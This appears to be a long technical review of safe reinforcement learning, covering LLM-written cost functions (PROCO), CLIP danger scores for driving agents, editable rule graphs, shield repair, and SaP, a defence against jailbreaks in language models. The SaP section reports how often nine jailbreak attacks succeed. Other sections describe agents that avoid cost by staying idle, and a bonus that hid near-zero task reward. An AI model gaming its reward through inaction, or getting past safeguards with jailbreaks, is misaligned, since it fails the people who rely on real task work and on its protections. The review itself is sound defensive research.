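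An earlier system, *E²CFD*, checked its cost functions with a syntax test, human review and training runs. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe it as the first use of a language model to design costs for safe reinforcement learning. In a single navigation task, the robot entered hazards 0.22 times per episode without a cost. With the generated costs, this fell to 0.02 when the program judged each function early in training, and to zero when it judged them later. But the robot can have accidents during every training run, whereas PROCO's check needs only recordings. The language model also wrote the score that ranked its own cost functions, so a misunderstanding of the task could affect both.

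### Simulating the missing accidents

The cost function can label a dangerous state, but the recordings may not show what leads to one. PROCO therefore trains seven neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keeps the best five. Starting from recorded states, it simulates the current policy with random noise added to the actions. A simulated step counts as unsafe if any of the five networks predicts a state that the cost function flags. PROCO keeps only the simulations that contain an unsafe step. It also uses the cost function to relabel the original recordings.

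For the simulated data, the update becomes more cautious:

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), max_{s' ∈ T̂(s, a)} min_{a'} Q_h(s', a') }.

Here T̂(s, a) is the set of next states that the networks predict, and the added maximum selects the worst of them. Suppose four networks predict that the robot stops in time, with a value of −1, and one predicts a collision, with a value of 1. Averaging the predictions would give −0.60, which would make the action look safe, while the cautious update gives 0.98.

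Each simulation lasts one step by default, but the program can still recognise dangers further ahead. If nearly every likely action in a recorded state leads to danger, that state gets a positive danger estimate, and the next update can raise the estimate for the state recorded before it. Simulated data affect only these estimates. The program learns rewards and the policy from the original recordings, so errors in the simulation can't introduce false rewards.

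### Why a wider danger zone reduces model error

PROCO's first guarantee is that every infeasible state gets a positive value if γ is close enough to 1. It assumes that every sequence of actions from an infeasible state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, and that the true next state is always among the networks' predictions. Xue and colleagues concede that real models rarely meet the second condition. All the networks are trained on the same recordings, so they may well make the same mistake about a collision that the recordings don't include.

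A second theorem allows for errors. It assumes that each predicted step is wrong by at most δ, and that similar distributions of states have similar average values of h, with a constant K limiting the difference. If a violation lies t steps ahead, the estimated value is then at least

(1 − γ^t) h_min + γ^t E[h(s_t)] − γ^t t K δ,

where h_min is the value of h for safe states. The last term is the accumulated model error, which grows with the number of steps.

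A wider danger zone makes t smaller. Suppose a robot that can't brake is 0.75 metres from a hazard and moves 0.15 metres per step. It reaches the zone's boundary in three steps if the boundary is 0.30 metres from the hazard, and in two steps if it is 0.45 metres away. If Kδ is 0.4, h is −1 or 1, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore, the lower limit is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 for three steps and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for two. Only the wider zone guarantees that the program classifies the state as infeasible.

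### What "over 400%" means

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks. In 12 of them, a robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. In the other five, robots that walked, ran or swam had to stay below a speed limit. The researchers removed all unsafe data from the recordings except 100 samples per task, which they kept to check the cost function.

They added PROCO to FISOR and to two other offline methods, LSPC and CAPS. The table gives averages over all tasks. A reward of 0 corresponds to the lowest total in the dataset and 1 to the highest. A cost of 1 or less counts as safe. Because the researchers scaled costs by 10, a score of 1 appears to mean a total cost of 10 per episode, so an agent that counts as safe can still commit violations.

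| Method | Reward | Cost | Safe tasks | Reward with PROCO | Cost with PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

An agent that copied the recorded actions had an average cost of 4.44. Without PROCO, all three safety methods had higher average costs, so a method that relies on recorded accidents can be less safe than imitation when the data contains no accidents.

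The paper reports safety improvements of over 400%, but a cost can't fall by more than 100%. The reported figures match the drop in average cost multiplied by 100, so a drop from 4.96 to 0.69 becomes 427%. In ordinary percentage terms, the three costs fell by 79%, 86% and 94%, which is still a large improvement.

Cost was lower with PROCO in 48 of the 51 combinations of method and task, and higher in the other three. For the walking robot, LSPC's cost rose from 0 to 2.08 and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83. A third theorem guarantees that, however inaccurate the networks are, adding PROCO never lowers the danger estimate for a recorded state unless the new estimate is still positive. This doesn't rule out the increases in cost, because the theorem covers only the estimates and a policy can become less safe for other reasons.

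### Which parts of PROCO mattered

The researchers also removed or changed parts of PROCO, using the version built on FISOR.

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| No simulated accidents | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| Recordings not relabelled | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| No noise in the simulated actions | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| No instruction to be cautious | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| No checks against data | 0.15 | 1.45 |
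| All simulated data also used for rewards and policy | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Simulations of five steps | 0.15 | 4.41 |

The written cost function seems to matter most. Relabelling the recordings with it cut FISOR's cost from 10.70 to 1.27, even without simulated accidents. Adding simulated accidents then roughly halved the remaining cost.

The five-step simulations support the argument about accumulating errors. Nearly all of the extra cost came from the navigation tasks, where movement is harder to predict. It reached 13.28 in one of them. In the five speed tasks, the cost stayed below 0.5.

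More rounds of rewriting also lowered the cost, from 1.45 with no rewriting to 1.35 with one round, 0.90 with five and 0.60 with ten. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback and how much from having more attempts. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for rewards written by language models. In a task with a key and a door, success rose from 58.3% with one attempt to 97.6% with feedback. But when the single attempt received equally detailed instructions, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from feedback, and choosing the best of several attempts was competitive. A similar test for PROCO would compare its rewriting with choosing the best of ten independently written cost functions.

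### What caution costs in reward

With PROCO, average reward fell by half for LSPC and by over 70% for CAPS and FISOR. Part of this loss is unavoidable, since an agent that ignores hazards can take shorter routes. However, in six of the 17 tasks, FISOR with PROCO earned a reward of 0.03 or less, about the same as in the worst recorded episode. An agent that earns almost no reward may be avoiding accidents mainly by not attempting its task.

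The instruction to be cautious did not always help. With the full method, HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, had no violations and a reward of 0.48. Without the instruction, it still had no violations, and its reward was 0.81. But in one box-pushing task, removing the instruction raised the cost from 0.30 to 3.98. The right safety margin therefore depends on the task, but PROCO aims to flag 10% to 30% of the safe data in every task.

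A little real unsafe data can also reduce the need for caution. With a tenth of the original unsafe data, FISOR alone earned rewards of 0.92 to 0.95 on HalfCheetah with almost no violations, more than twice its reward with PROCO. Across all tasks, though, its average cost was about 6.9, compared with about 0.75 with PROCO. Xue and colleagues conclude that leaving out PROCO is reasonable only when all of the original unsafe data are available, because FISOR then earns more reward but is somewhat less safe.

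### Wrong descriptions and missing accidents

PROCO still needs somebody to ground the cost function by describing what each number in the observation means, and the function can be no better than that description. Xue and colleagues point out that an expert could write the function instead, so the language model mainly saves labour.

Suppose the description for the box-pushing robot swaps the sensor readings for hazards and for the box. The language model then writes an otherwise correct program that penalizes being near the box instead of the hazards, so the robot learns to avoid the box it should push. Testing the program on the unsafe samples would probably reveal a problem, because the robot in them is often near a hazard but not the box. But the feedback in the paper's examples includes only the share of samples caught and a request for more caution, so the language model might widen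 the zone around the box without fixing the mistake.

Without unsafe samples, even that warning disappears. The remaining check requires the function to flag 10% to 30% of the safe data, which a function that measures distance to the box could easily do. The paper presents PROCO as suitable for data without accidents, but all of its main results used the 100 unsafe samples. The version without checks dropped both checks together, so the experiments don't show how well the check on safe data works alone.

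*When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports that misreading the environment was one of two recurring faults in the reward functions that language models wrote from a basic description. With a complete description, every function used only valid fields and action numbers, but a function can use a valid field and still measure the wrong thing.

Passing the check on unsafe samples is also limited evidence. If the 100 samples were chosen at random, a function that misses 3% of unsafe states would still catch all 100 about one time in twenty. The actual evidence is weaker because the language model keeps rewriting the function until it passes on the same samples.

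Widening the danger zone also requires a hazard that varies by degree, for example with distance or speed. A stove is either on or off, so a more cautious version of "don't leave while the stove is on" might flag every state in which the stove is on, which would classify cooking as unsafe. And no cost function can detect a leaking pipe if nothing in the observation indicates the leak.

For the same reason, PROCO works only when the observation is a list of numbers with known meanings. Xue and colleagues say it can't yet handle camera images because models that process images and text can't write accurate enough cost functions for them, and asking such a model to judge every recorded image would cost too much.

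## Testing whether image and text models warn before a collision

CLIP, a model from 2021, takes much less computation to run on camera images than the models Xue and colleagues ruled out. It turns pictures and phrases into vectors, and a picture's vector is usually close to the vector of a phrase describing it. Comparing one picture with eight phrases takes about 7 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. This is fast enough for a program to score pictures of a car throughout training, using CLIP's weights as the stored safety knowledge.

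Simulators usually assign a cost only once a collision has begun, but an image can show the barrier earlier. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (June 2026), Tetteh and Fleming claimed that CLIP gives this advance warning and makes the Lagrange multiplier rise sooner. They tested the claim more thoroughly in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (September 2026) and found no evidence for it.

### Two scores from one picture

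The program compares each picture with four phrases for good situations and four for dangerous ones, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Let u⁺ be the picture's average cosine similarity to the good phrases and u⁻ its average similarity to the dangerous ones. The good score and the danger score are

r_clip = (u⁺ + 1) / 2 and c_clip = (u⁻ + 1) / 2.

The good score adds a bonus to the reward r at each step:

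r' = r + 0.1 κ r_clip, where κ = |2σ(100(u⁺ − u⁻)) − 1|.

Here σ is the sigmoid function. The weight κ is near 0 when the picture fits both groups of phrases equally well and approaches 1 as the difference grows. In sample videos from the hardest driving setting, the median of κ was between 0.90 and 0.98, so it filtered out very little.

The danger score enters the update of the multiplier λ. After each round of training, the program averages the score over all steps and calculates

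(J_C − d) + η₂ (c̄_clip − τ),

with d = 25, η₂ = 0.01 and τ = 0.5. Without the second term, this is the ordinary update. The simulator's own cost doesn't change, and the policy receives neither the picture nor the scores.

### Fewer catastrophes in one setting, more in another

Most of the evidence comes from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Its Hard setting has the largest map and the densest traffic. In a second simulator, Bullet Safety-Gym, a car must reach a goal while avoiding eight puddles and a moving box. Tetteh and Fleming compared an ordinary Lagrangian agent with one that also used CLIP. They call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100, four times the budget. Each run in the table is a separate training run. The last column gives the difference in percentage points with its 95% confidence interval.

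| Setting | Runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (5.3 to 35.3) |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to 14.0) |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −0.5 (−3.1 to 1.9) |

On Hard, nine of the ten runs with CLIP had fewer catastrophes than the matching run without it. On Easy, all three runs with CLIP had more, although three runs are too few for an exact test to establish a difference. There was no detectable change on Medium or Bullet. Even on Hard, the average cost fell only from 149.8 to 105.1, still more than four times the budget.

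Repeating the training with the same settings gave different results. A second set of five runs with CLIP had catastrophe rates of 25.2% on Easy, 21.2% on Medium and 27.6% on Hard. The Hard rate was 8.2 points worse than in the first set, and 11.5 points worse on the four random seeds shared by both sets. Combining all 15 Hard runs gives a rate of about 22%, so the improvement is probably real but may be smaller than 12.2 points.

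The June paper reported its clearest gain on Medium, where catastrophes fell from 41% to 26%. The gain disappeared in September, when Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic, started a new simulator for each episode and ran more episodes. The trained policies also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which change removed it. Both evaluations used roads from the training pool, although the June paper described its roads as unseen, so the results don't show how well either agent would drive on new roads.

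### Safe because it stays still

A car can also avoid collisions by hardly moving. On Hard, 28.6% of the episodes with CLIP had no cost and a total reward below 20, compared with 5.2% without CLIP. Most of these idle episodes came from two of the ten runs.

An episode with no cost can't be a catastrophe, so all the catastrophes happened in the remaining episodes. Among those, the catastrophe rate was 19.4 / 71.4 = 27% with CLIP and 31.6 / 94.8 = 33% without it. By this rough calculation, leaving out the idle episodes halves the difference, from about 12 percentage points to 6.

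Total reward doesn't reveal the problem either. The average on Hard rose from −653 to −468 with CLIP, but that doesn't necessarily mean the car drove better, because a parked car would get a reward near zero. Across all 36 MetaDrive runs, average reward and average cost had a correlation of −0.995, so a high reward mostly meant a low cost.

Inactivity was a bigger problem on FormulaOne, a simulated race track with seven stages. Tetteh and Fleming ran 1,000 episodes with agents trained by six methods, and no agent completed even one stage. Agents that travelled further had higher costs. The agent trained with ordinary, unconstrained reinforcement learning travelled 5.7 units at an average cost of 342, while the agent with CLIP travelled 2.3 units at a cost of 16.

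Tetteh and Fleming had presented this agent as the only one that stayed within its budget and still earned a substantial reward. Its training reward was 31.8, but almost all of that was the CLIP bonus, which the agent could collect without getting anywhere. In a later test without the bonus, it earned 0.06, about as little as the constrained agents they had criticised for earning almost nothing. The bonus had hidden that the agent was in Li and Shi's inaction trap.

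### Why the danger score barely moved the multiplier

On FormulaOne, the danger score averaged 0.624 in the main runs with the multiplier term, so it contributed 0.01 × (0.624 − 0.5) = 0.00124 to the update. Across all training runs that used such a term, the typical gap between cost and budget was 15.2, about 12,000 times as large as that contribution.

The optimiser rescales each update, so a small term has a noticeable effect mainly when it changes the sign of the sum. In 8,572 training rounds across 189 runs, the danger term never reversed the sign of a non-zero cost gap. Tetteh and Fleming also recalculated λ from the training records without the danger term, and λ changed by at most 0.00036 in any run. The June paper had reported that λ rose faster with the term, but in the September analysis the average difference never exceeded 0.029, and its direction varied from run to run.

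Averaging the danger score over an episode discards its timing, and a larger η₂ would not restore it. Suppose the score is 0.9 for three steps of a ten-step episode and 0.6 for the other seven. The average is 0.69 whether the three high scores come just before a collision or just after it, so an early warning and a late one have the same effect on λ.

A perfect collision detector would have the same problem. Suppose it scores 1 during contact and 0 otherwise, in episodes of 1,000 steps. The average score is then J_C / 1000, and the update balances when

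(J_C − 25) + 0.01 (J_C / 1000 − 0.5) = 0,

which gives J_C ≈ 25.005. The detector has only shifted the budget from 25 to 25.005. The same holds for any score whose average has a straight-line relationship with average cost, because adding it is equivalent to choosing a different budget.

### Where the improvement on Hard came from

With the multiplier term ruled out, the reward bonus is the main remaining difference between the two agents on Hard. The wording of the phrases doesn't seem to matter much. With just "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation", the catastrophe rate on Hard was 22.2%, and with a third set of phrases it was 20.4%. With each of the three sets, the agent also did worse than the ordinary agent on Easy.

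In October, Tetteh and Fleming tested whether κ has to match the current picture (*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, 2026). They trained new agents on Hard, some with κ fixed at 0.85 and others with κ values recorded in a different episode.

| Weight κ | Runs | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| No CLIP | 10 | 28.1% |
| From the current picture | 10 | 19.2% |
| Fixed at 0.85 | 15 | 17.6% |
| From another episode | 15 | 21.0% |

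The fixed weight did at least as well as the real one, so the improvement doesn't depend on κ tracking what is happening on the road. The fixed weight's 10.6-point advantage over no CLIP was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but smaller than the 13.3 points the experiment could reliably detect, so its size is uncertain.

Tetteh and Fleming may go too far in concluding that the safety gain can arise without visual information about the current frame. They describe replacing κ, but the bonus also contains the good score. If that score still came from the current frame, the experiment rules out only κ as the source of the gain. Testing an agent with a constant bonus and no CLIP score would settle the question.

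### Looking for a warning before contact

The direct test for advance warning used FormulaOne. Tetteh and Fleming recorded 180 episodes from agents trained with CLIP and 180 from agents trained without it. For each step without contact, they checked whether a collision followed within the next 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps last 1.6 seconds).

For each period, they calculated how often a randomly chosen step before a collision scored higher than a randomly chosen other step. Guessing gives 0.5, and a useful warning signal should be well above that. They tested the good score, the danger score, κ and the difference u⁺ − u⁻, both as recorded and after adjusting for differences between episodes. All 96 results were between 0.149 and 0.497. The danger score ranged from 0.199 to 0.462, so it tended to be lower before a collision. The step number, which only measures how far into the episode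 the step is, did better, at 0.512 to 0.614.

The weight κ was better at identifying a collision already in progress. It scored 0.78 after Tetteh and Fleming adjusted it to the track, but they used the same pictures for the adjustment and the test. In any case, the simulator already reports collisions as they happen.

A score that reliably fell before collisions could also serve as a warning. The October paper tested whether scores rose or fell before collisions, using agents trained without CLIP so that the scores couldn't affect their driving. Across 130 collisions on FormulaOne, κ fell about 20 steps beforehand. The fall remained when Tetteh and Fleming compared moments with the nearest hazard at the same distance, so the pictures contained some information about the coming collision.

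That information doesn't seem to concern the hazard itself. The fall was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away, but only 0.34 when it was close, with a confidence interval that included zero. They didn't directly test whether the two falls differed. Changing the phrases gave stronger evidence. The next table shows, in standard deviations, how the pictures' average similarity to four sets of phrases changed before a collision.

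| Phrases | Change before a collision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original good phrases | −0.53 | −0.87 to −0.19 |
| The same phrases, negated | −0.51 | −0.84 to −0.17 |
| Nonsense, such as "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 | −0.73 to 0.00 |
| Other scenes, such as "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 | 0.03 to 0.86 |

Describing the car as not driving safely barely changed the score, just as negating sentences had made little difference in earlier similarity tests. The score mostly measures how much the picture looks like a race car on a track. A car that has turned sideways no longer fits that description, even if there is no barrier in view.

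The fall also depended on the camera position. It appeared only in the driver's view on FormulaOne, only from overhead in one other task, and from three of the four cameras in another. In MetaDrive, which gives CLIP a view from above, κ showed no detectable change at any of 51 time steps around 416 collisions. The September paper had not tested for advance warning there. CLIP therefore seems to have reduced catastrophes on Hard in a simulator where its score gives no measurable warning.

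### Stronger models and other uses of the score

These findings apply mainly to one small version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. With the same eight phrases, the danger score from a larger version, ViT-L/14, did rise before collisions, by 0.84 standard deviations. The score from Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, rose by 0.29. Tetteh and Fleming compared each collision with randomly chosen moments from the same episode and redrew those moments 200 times. The rise was clear every time for ViT-L/14 and 72% of the time for Qwen2-VL.

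A likely reason is that the small model barely distinguishes the good phrases from the dangerous ones. The average vectors of the two groups of phrases have a cosine similarity of 0.962 in the small model and 0.913 in the larger one. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the eight phrases with "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision", the small model's danger score also rose before collisions, by 0.39. The September result therefore does not reflect a general limit of such models. But they ran the checks on hazard distance and rewritten phrases only with the small model, so the larger model's score could also be responding to the scene.

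There is also no good evidence that a better score leads to a safer agent. In training on FormulaOne, the average cost was 26.9 with ViT-L/14 and 22.5 with ViT-B/32. With Qwen2-VL it was 45.5, compared with 30.5 for ViT-B/32 in a different set of runs. These comparisons are weak evidence about safety, since no agent completed a stage and the runs with Qwen2-VL differed in other ways. All the runs also averaged the danger score before it reached λ, so any advance warning would have been lost.

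Another option is to train a model specifically to give warnings. In *Observe Before You Alert*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) adapted Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer image and text model, using 6,406 dashcam clips. Their system, VLAlert, examines eight frames at a time, so it has information about movement that a single picture lacks. Each second, it stays silent, keeps observing or alerts the driver. Its training labels mark the five seconds before an accident or similar event as the time to alert.

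VLAlert scored 0.689 at distinguishing those seconds from others, on the same scale where guessing scores 0.5. A specialised collision predictor scored 0.610, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model, scored 0.568. These scores are evidence that video contains some advance warning and that training helps a model detect it. However, VLAlert warns a human driver, and the experiment didn't use its warnings to train a reinforcement learning agent.

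A program could preserve the timing of a danger score by applying it as a penalty at the step where it occurs, giving it to the policy as a safety hint, or using it in a shield. The September experiments did none of these. Each would also make false alarms matter more. Only 19% of the seconds in which VLAlert gave an alert fell within the labelled warning period, so a shield that braked at every alert would brake unnecessarily about four times out of five.

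## Applying and changing stored constraints while the agent runs

A safety cost shapes an agent only during training. A programmer could delete the cost function afterwards without changing what the agent does. Suppose an agent has learned to turn off the stove before it leaves, and its owner now wants soup to simmer unattended. Editing the cost function has no effect unless the agent trains again. Retraining takes time, may cause new accidents and can change behaviour that the owner was happy with.

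Some policies can follow a changed rule without retraining because they have learned to obey whatever limits their instructions state. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small language model on workflow tasks, subtracting 1 from the reward whenever an attempt broke a stated rule. In one task, the instructions limited requests to an outside service. Under a tight limit, the model finished without a violation in 91.7% of attempts. When the instructions allowed more requests, it used the extra allowance without breaking a rule in 93.8% of attempts. But in a workflow where receiving an approval changed the rules for publishing, it finished without a violation in only 62.5% of attempts, compared with 27.1% for a model trained without the penalty. Training with the penalty helped a lot, but nothing blocked the remaining violations.

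### A graph of rules that people can edit

*Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications* (Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, 2026) proposes keeping such rules outside the policy, in a knowledge graph that a program queries at every step. The graph G contains applicability rules, which describe when an action makes sense; hard constraints, which forbid actions; and soft preferences, which attach a penalty to permitted actions.

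For a hard constraint, C(s, a, G) is 1 if action a is forbidden in state s and 0 otherwise. The feasible actions are

A_G(s) = { a : C(s, a, G) = 0 },

and the program restricts the policy to them:

π̃(a | s, G) ∝ π(a | s, G) · 1[a ∈ A_G(s)].

This is ordinary masking, with the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1, and Khandelwal and colleagues don't present it as new. They propose letting people change what the mask forbids by editing the graph.

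Preferences change the reward instead:

r_G(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ c_P(s, a, G).

This has the same form as the penalised reward in a CMDP, but c_P measures something undesirable, such as noise or energy use, and there is no budget.

### One edit of each kind

Suppose a company decides that a tool now needs a supervisor's approval. Before this decision, the agent's policy assigned probability 0.90 to using the tool, 0.09 to waiting and 0.01 to asking the supervisor something. Somebody adds a hard constraint that forbids the tool until approval arrives. At the next step, the agent waits with probability 0.9 and asks with probability 0.1, without any change to its network.

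It doesn't work well under the new rule, though. If these probabilities stay the same, the agent takes ten steps on average to ask for approval, because it never needed approval in training. Khandelwal and colleagues accept that a policy may perform poorly when an edit removes many of its options, and would allow limited further training to fix this.

A new preference, by contrast, doesn't change what a trained policy network does until the network is trained further. Suppose a robot can take a fast route, which earns 5 and uses 4 units of energy, or a slow one, which earns 4 and uses 1 unit. Its policy takes the fast route with probability 0.9. The owner then adds a preference for saving energy when the deadline is more than five minutes away, with λ = 0.5. When the preference applies, the fast route is worth 5 − 2 = 3 and the slow one 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the robot should switch. Its policy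 still takes the fast route with probability 0.9, because the network doesn't calculate rewards when it chooses an action.

Khandelwal and colleagues also suggest reweighting the permitted actions directly. They give no formula, but one option is to multiply each probability by e^(−λc). The probability of the fast route would then drop from 0.90 to about 0.67, so the robot would still usually take it. Reweighting single steps could also increase the robot's total energy use, since an action that saves energy now may lead to higher use later.

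They cite Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 result on reward shaping to support the idea that such edits have controlled effects. That seems to be the wrong result to rely on, because it describes extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged, whereas a preference is supposed to change it.

Further training could also damage safe behaviour that the agent has already learned. To prevent this, *SafeAdapt* (2026) calculates a region of network parameters around the old policy, certifies that region as safe, and keeps later training inside it. The adapted policy is then at least as safe on the original task as the old one. The certificate covers only the old safety requirements, so it wouldn't help with a new requirement.

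An applicability rule has the weakest effect. Suppose a rule in the graph allows only items marked dishwasher safe in the dishwasher, and the owner removes that mark from a wooden bowl. The program doesn't enforce the rule, but it can pass a numerical summary of the graph to the policy, which may have learned to respond to such changes if it trained on many different graphs. To keep the bowl out every time, the owner has to turn the rule into a hard constraint.

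### What the proposal leaves untested

This position paper reports no experiments. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest measuring how well an agent performs right after an edit, how often it breaks the new constraints, and how quickly it recovers with a fixed amount of training. Until someone takes these measurements, the claim that edits are a practical substitute for retraining is supported only by the paper's argument.

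They worry most about grounding. If it fails, a correct edit may change nothing or change the wrong thing, so they call reliable grounding a prerequisite for the guarantees they claim. For example, a program might record a supervisor's "OK, I'll look at it" as approval. The agent would then use the tool without permission, even though the constraint was right and the mask worked as designed.

Some new limits would also have to apply several steps in advance, as with the water tank, and Alshiekh and colleagues' program would have to solve the whole game again after each edit. An edit could contradict an existing rule and leave no permitted action, and the formula for the restricted policy would then have no action probabilities to scale up.

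### Repairing a specification after it fails

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) tests a shield that changes its own rules when they conflict. One task was to control a mine pump. The pump has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The original specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together, but in the test they did.

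When the program detects a broken assumption, it pauses the agent, searches for a weaker specification that fits what has happened and that the agent can satisfy, and then builds a new shield. In the mine, the repaired rule only required the pump to run in high water if there was no methane. The table gives compliance with the repaired rules, where 1 is perfect, and the reward after the change.

| Controller | Compliance in training | Compliance after the change | Reward after the change |
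|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent with adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |
| Learning agent with fixed shield | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
| CPO, trained on a cost | 1.00 | 0.01 | −780 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, trained on a cost | 1.00 | 0.01 | −691 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |

The agents trained on a cost had learned to comply under conditions that no longer held. The fixed shield did no better, so storing rules outside the policy helps here only if something updates them. However, this experiment changed the environment, not what the owner wanted. Agents trained on a cost also don't always fail this way. In a version of Seaquest where oxygen began to run out faster than expected, both cost-trained agents still avoided running out, but they were so cautious that they earned much less than the agent with the adaptive shield.

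Letting a program weaken safety rules is risky. In the mine, the program relaxed the rule against flooding and kept the rule against explosions, which is the sensible choice. But the proof that a repair is sound would also cover the opposite choice, because it only requires the new rules to be weaker and possible to satisfy. The changes are readable, so a person could approve them first, but the pump would have to wait for approval.

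### Boundaries inside a language model

Rules about pumps and tools refer to facts that a program can test. Harmful text is much harder to define in terms of such facts, since a novel about a kidnapping and instructions for one may mention the same things. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduces SaP (Safety Polytope), a method that instead learns the constraints from examples and stores them as boundaries in the model's internal representation.

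A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each token, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. SaP takes the hidden state h from one layer, and a small added network, the concept encoder, converts it into 16,384 features f. The text so far counts as safe if

φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k for every k from 1 to K,

where φ_k is a list of learned weights and ξ_k a learned threshold. Each inequality defines a flat boundary with a safe side and an unsafe side. Crossing any one of them makes the text count as unsafe.

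For example, suppose there are two features, and the boundaries cap the first at 2 and the second at 3. A state with features (1, 4) is within the first limit but exceeds the second by 1, so it counts as unsafe.

The program learns the weights and thresholds from texts labelled safe or unsafe, without being told what kind of harm they contain. A safe text adds

max(0, κ + φ_k · f − ξ_k)

to the loss for every boundary, so training pushes it inside all of them by at least a margin κ. An unsafe text adds max(0, κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z) for a single boundary z, usually the one it crosses by most. With κ = 1, an unsafe text at (1, 4) adds nothing, because it is already a full unit outside. A safe text at (1, 2.5) adds 0.5, because it is only half a unit inside the second boundary. The program also reassigns some unsafe texts to other boundaries that they cross, so that a few boundaries don't do all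 the work.

While the model is writing, SaP checks the hidden state before each new token. If the state is outside, the program looks for the closest state h' inside:

minimise ‖h' − h‖₁ subject to φ_k · f(h') ≤ ξ_k for every k,

where ‖h' − h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. If the features could be changed directly, (1, 4) would become (1, 3). The model then chooses its next token from the corrected state. This resembles the projection of unsafe robot speeds that Jin and colleagues describe, but it changes the model's internal numbers and leaves every token available. In practice, SaP takes 100 small steps that trade the size of the change against a penalty for crossing boundaries, so the corrected state may still be slightly outside.

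Unlike training a policy on a cost, SaP doesn't change the model's weights, so turning it off restores the original model. SaP also learns from labelled examples rather than from trial and error with rewards. But a policy trained on a cost can learn to plan ahead, for instance by walking back to the stove before leaving, while SaP reacts only once a state has crossed a boundary.

Chen and colleagues base the idea on a theoretical result that safe policies in CMDPs also form a region with flat boundaries. That result concerns a policy's average behaviour over time, but SaP tests single hidden states, so the guarantee doesn't carry over. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SaP lacks a rigorous theory.

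### Effects on harmful output and ordinary ability

Chen and colleagues tested three models against nine attacks, which are ways of writing prompts that get a model to produce harmful text. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded without and with SaP, with a separate column for one of them, the adaptive attack. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | All nine attacks | Adaptive attack | MMLU score |
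|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% → 0.26% | 60% → 2% | 45.8% → 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% → 3.25% | 100% → 14% | 63.4% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% → 11.81% | 100% → 100% | 52.7% → 52.7% |

SaP greatly reduced harmful output with almost no loss on MMLU. On Qwen2, the adaptive attack still succeeded every time, while the other eight attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time on average.

Correcting the state did much less damage than a simpler defence that replaced the next token with "Sorry" whenever a state was outside the safe region. That defence lowered Ministral's MMLU score to 28.5%, not far above guessing. Accurate detection didn't guarantee good correction. On Llama2, an ordinary neural classifier identified unsafe states more accurately than SaP (97.3% against 91.2%), but about 5% of attacks still succeeded when the program used the classifier to correct those states.

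Chen and colleagues report that under many attacks SaP could make the output incoherent, especially with Ministral. An attack that produces incoherent text has failed, since the text is harmless, but a user would want a coherent refusal.

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) compared SaP with their own method and obtained weaker results for SaP than Chen and colleagues had. Averaged over all attacks except the adaptive one, SaP reduced the attack success rate from 51% to 24% on Ministral and from 24% to 5% on Qwen2, but the rate rose slightly on Llama2, from 6.1% to 6.9%. One likely reason is that Tran, Verma and colleagues tested SaP on harmful requests that were absent from training. Chen and colleagues tested it on a held-out fifth of their attack prompts, which may have asked for the same things as the training prompts.

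Tran and colleagues also found a loss of ability that did not show up in MMLU scores. Qwen2's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24.9% to 12.6% with SaP and to 13.0% with their own method. MMLU's multiple-choice answers are short, so it may be a poor test of whether corrections disturb longer reasoning.

### Who can read, check and edit the constraint

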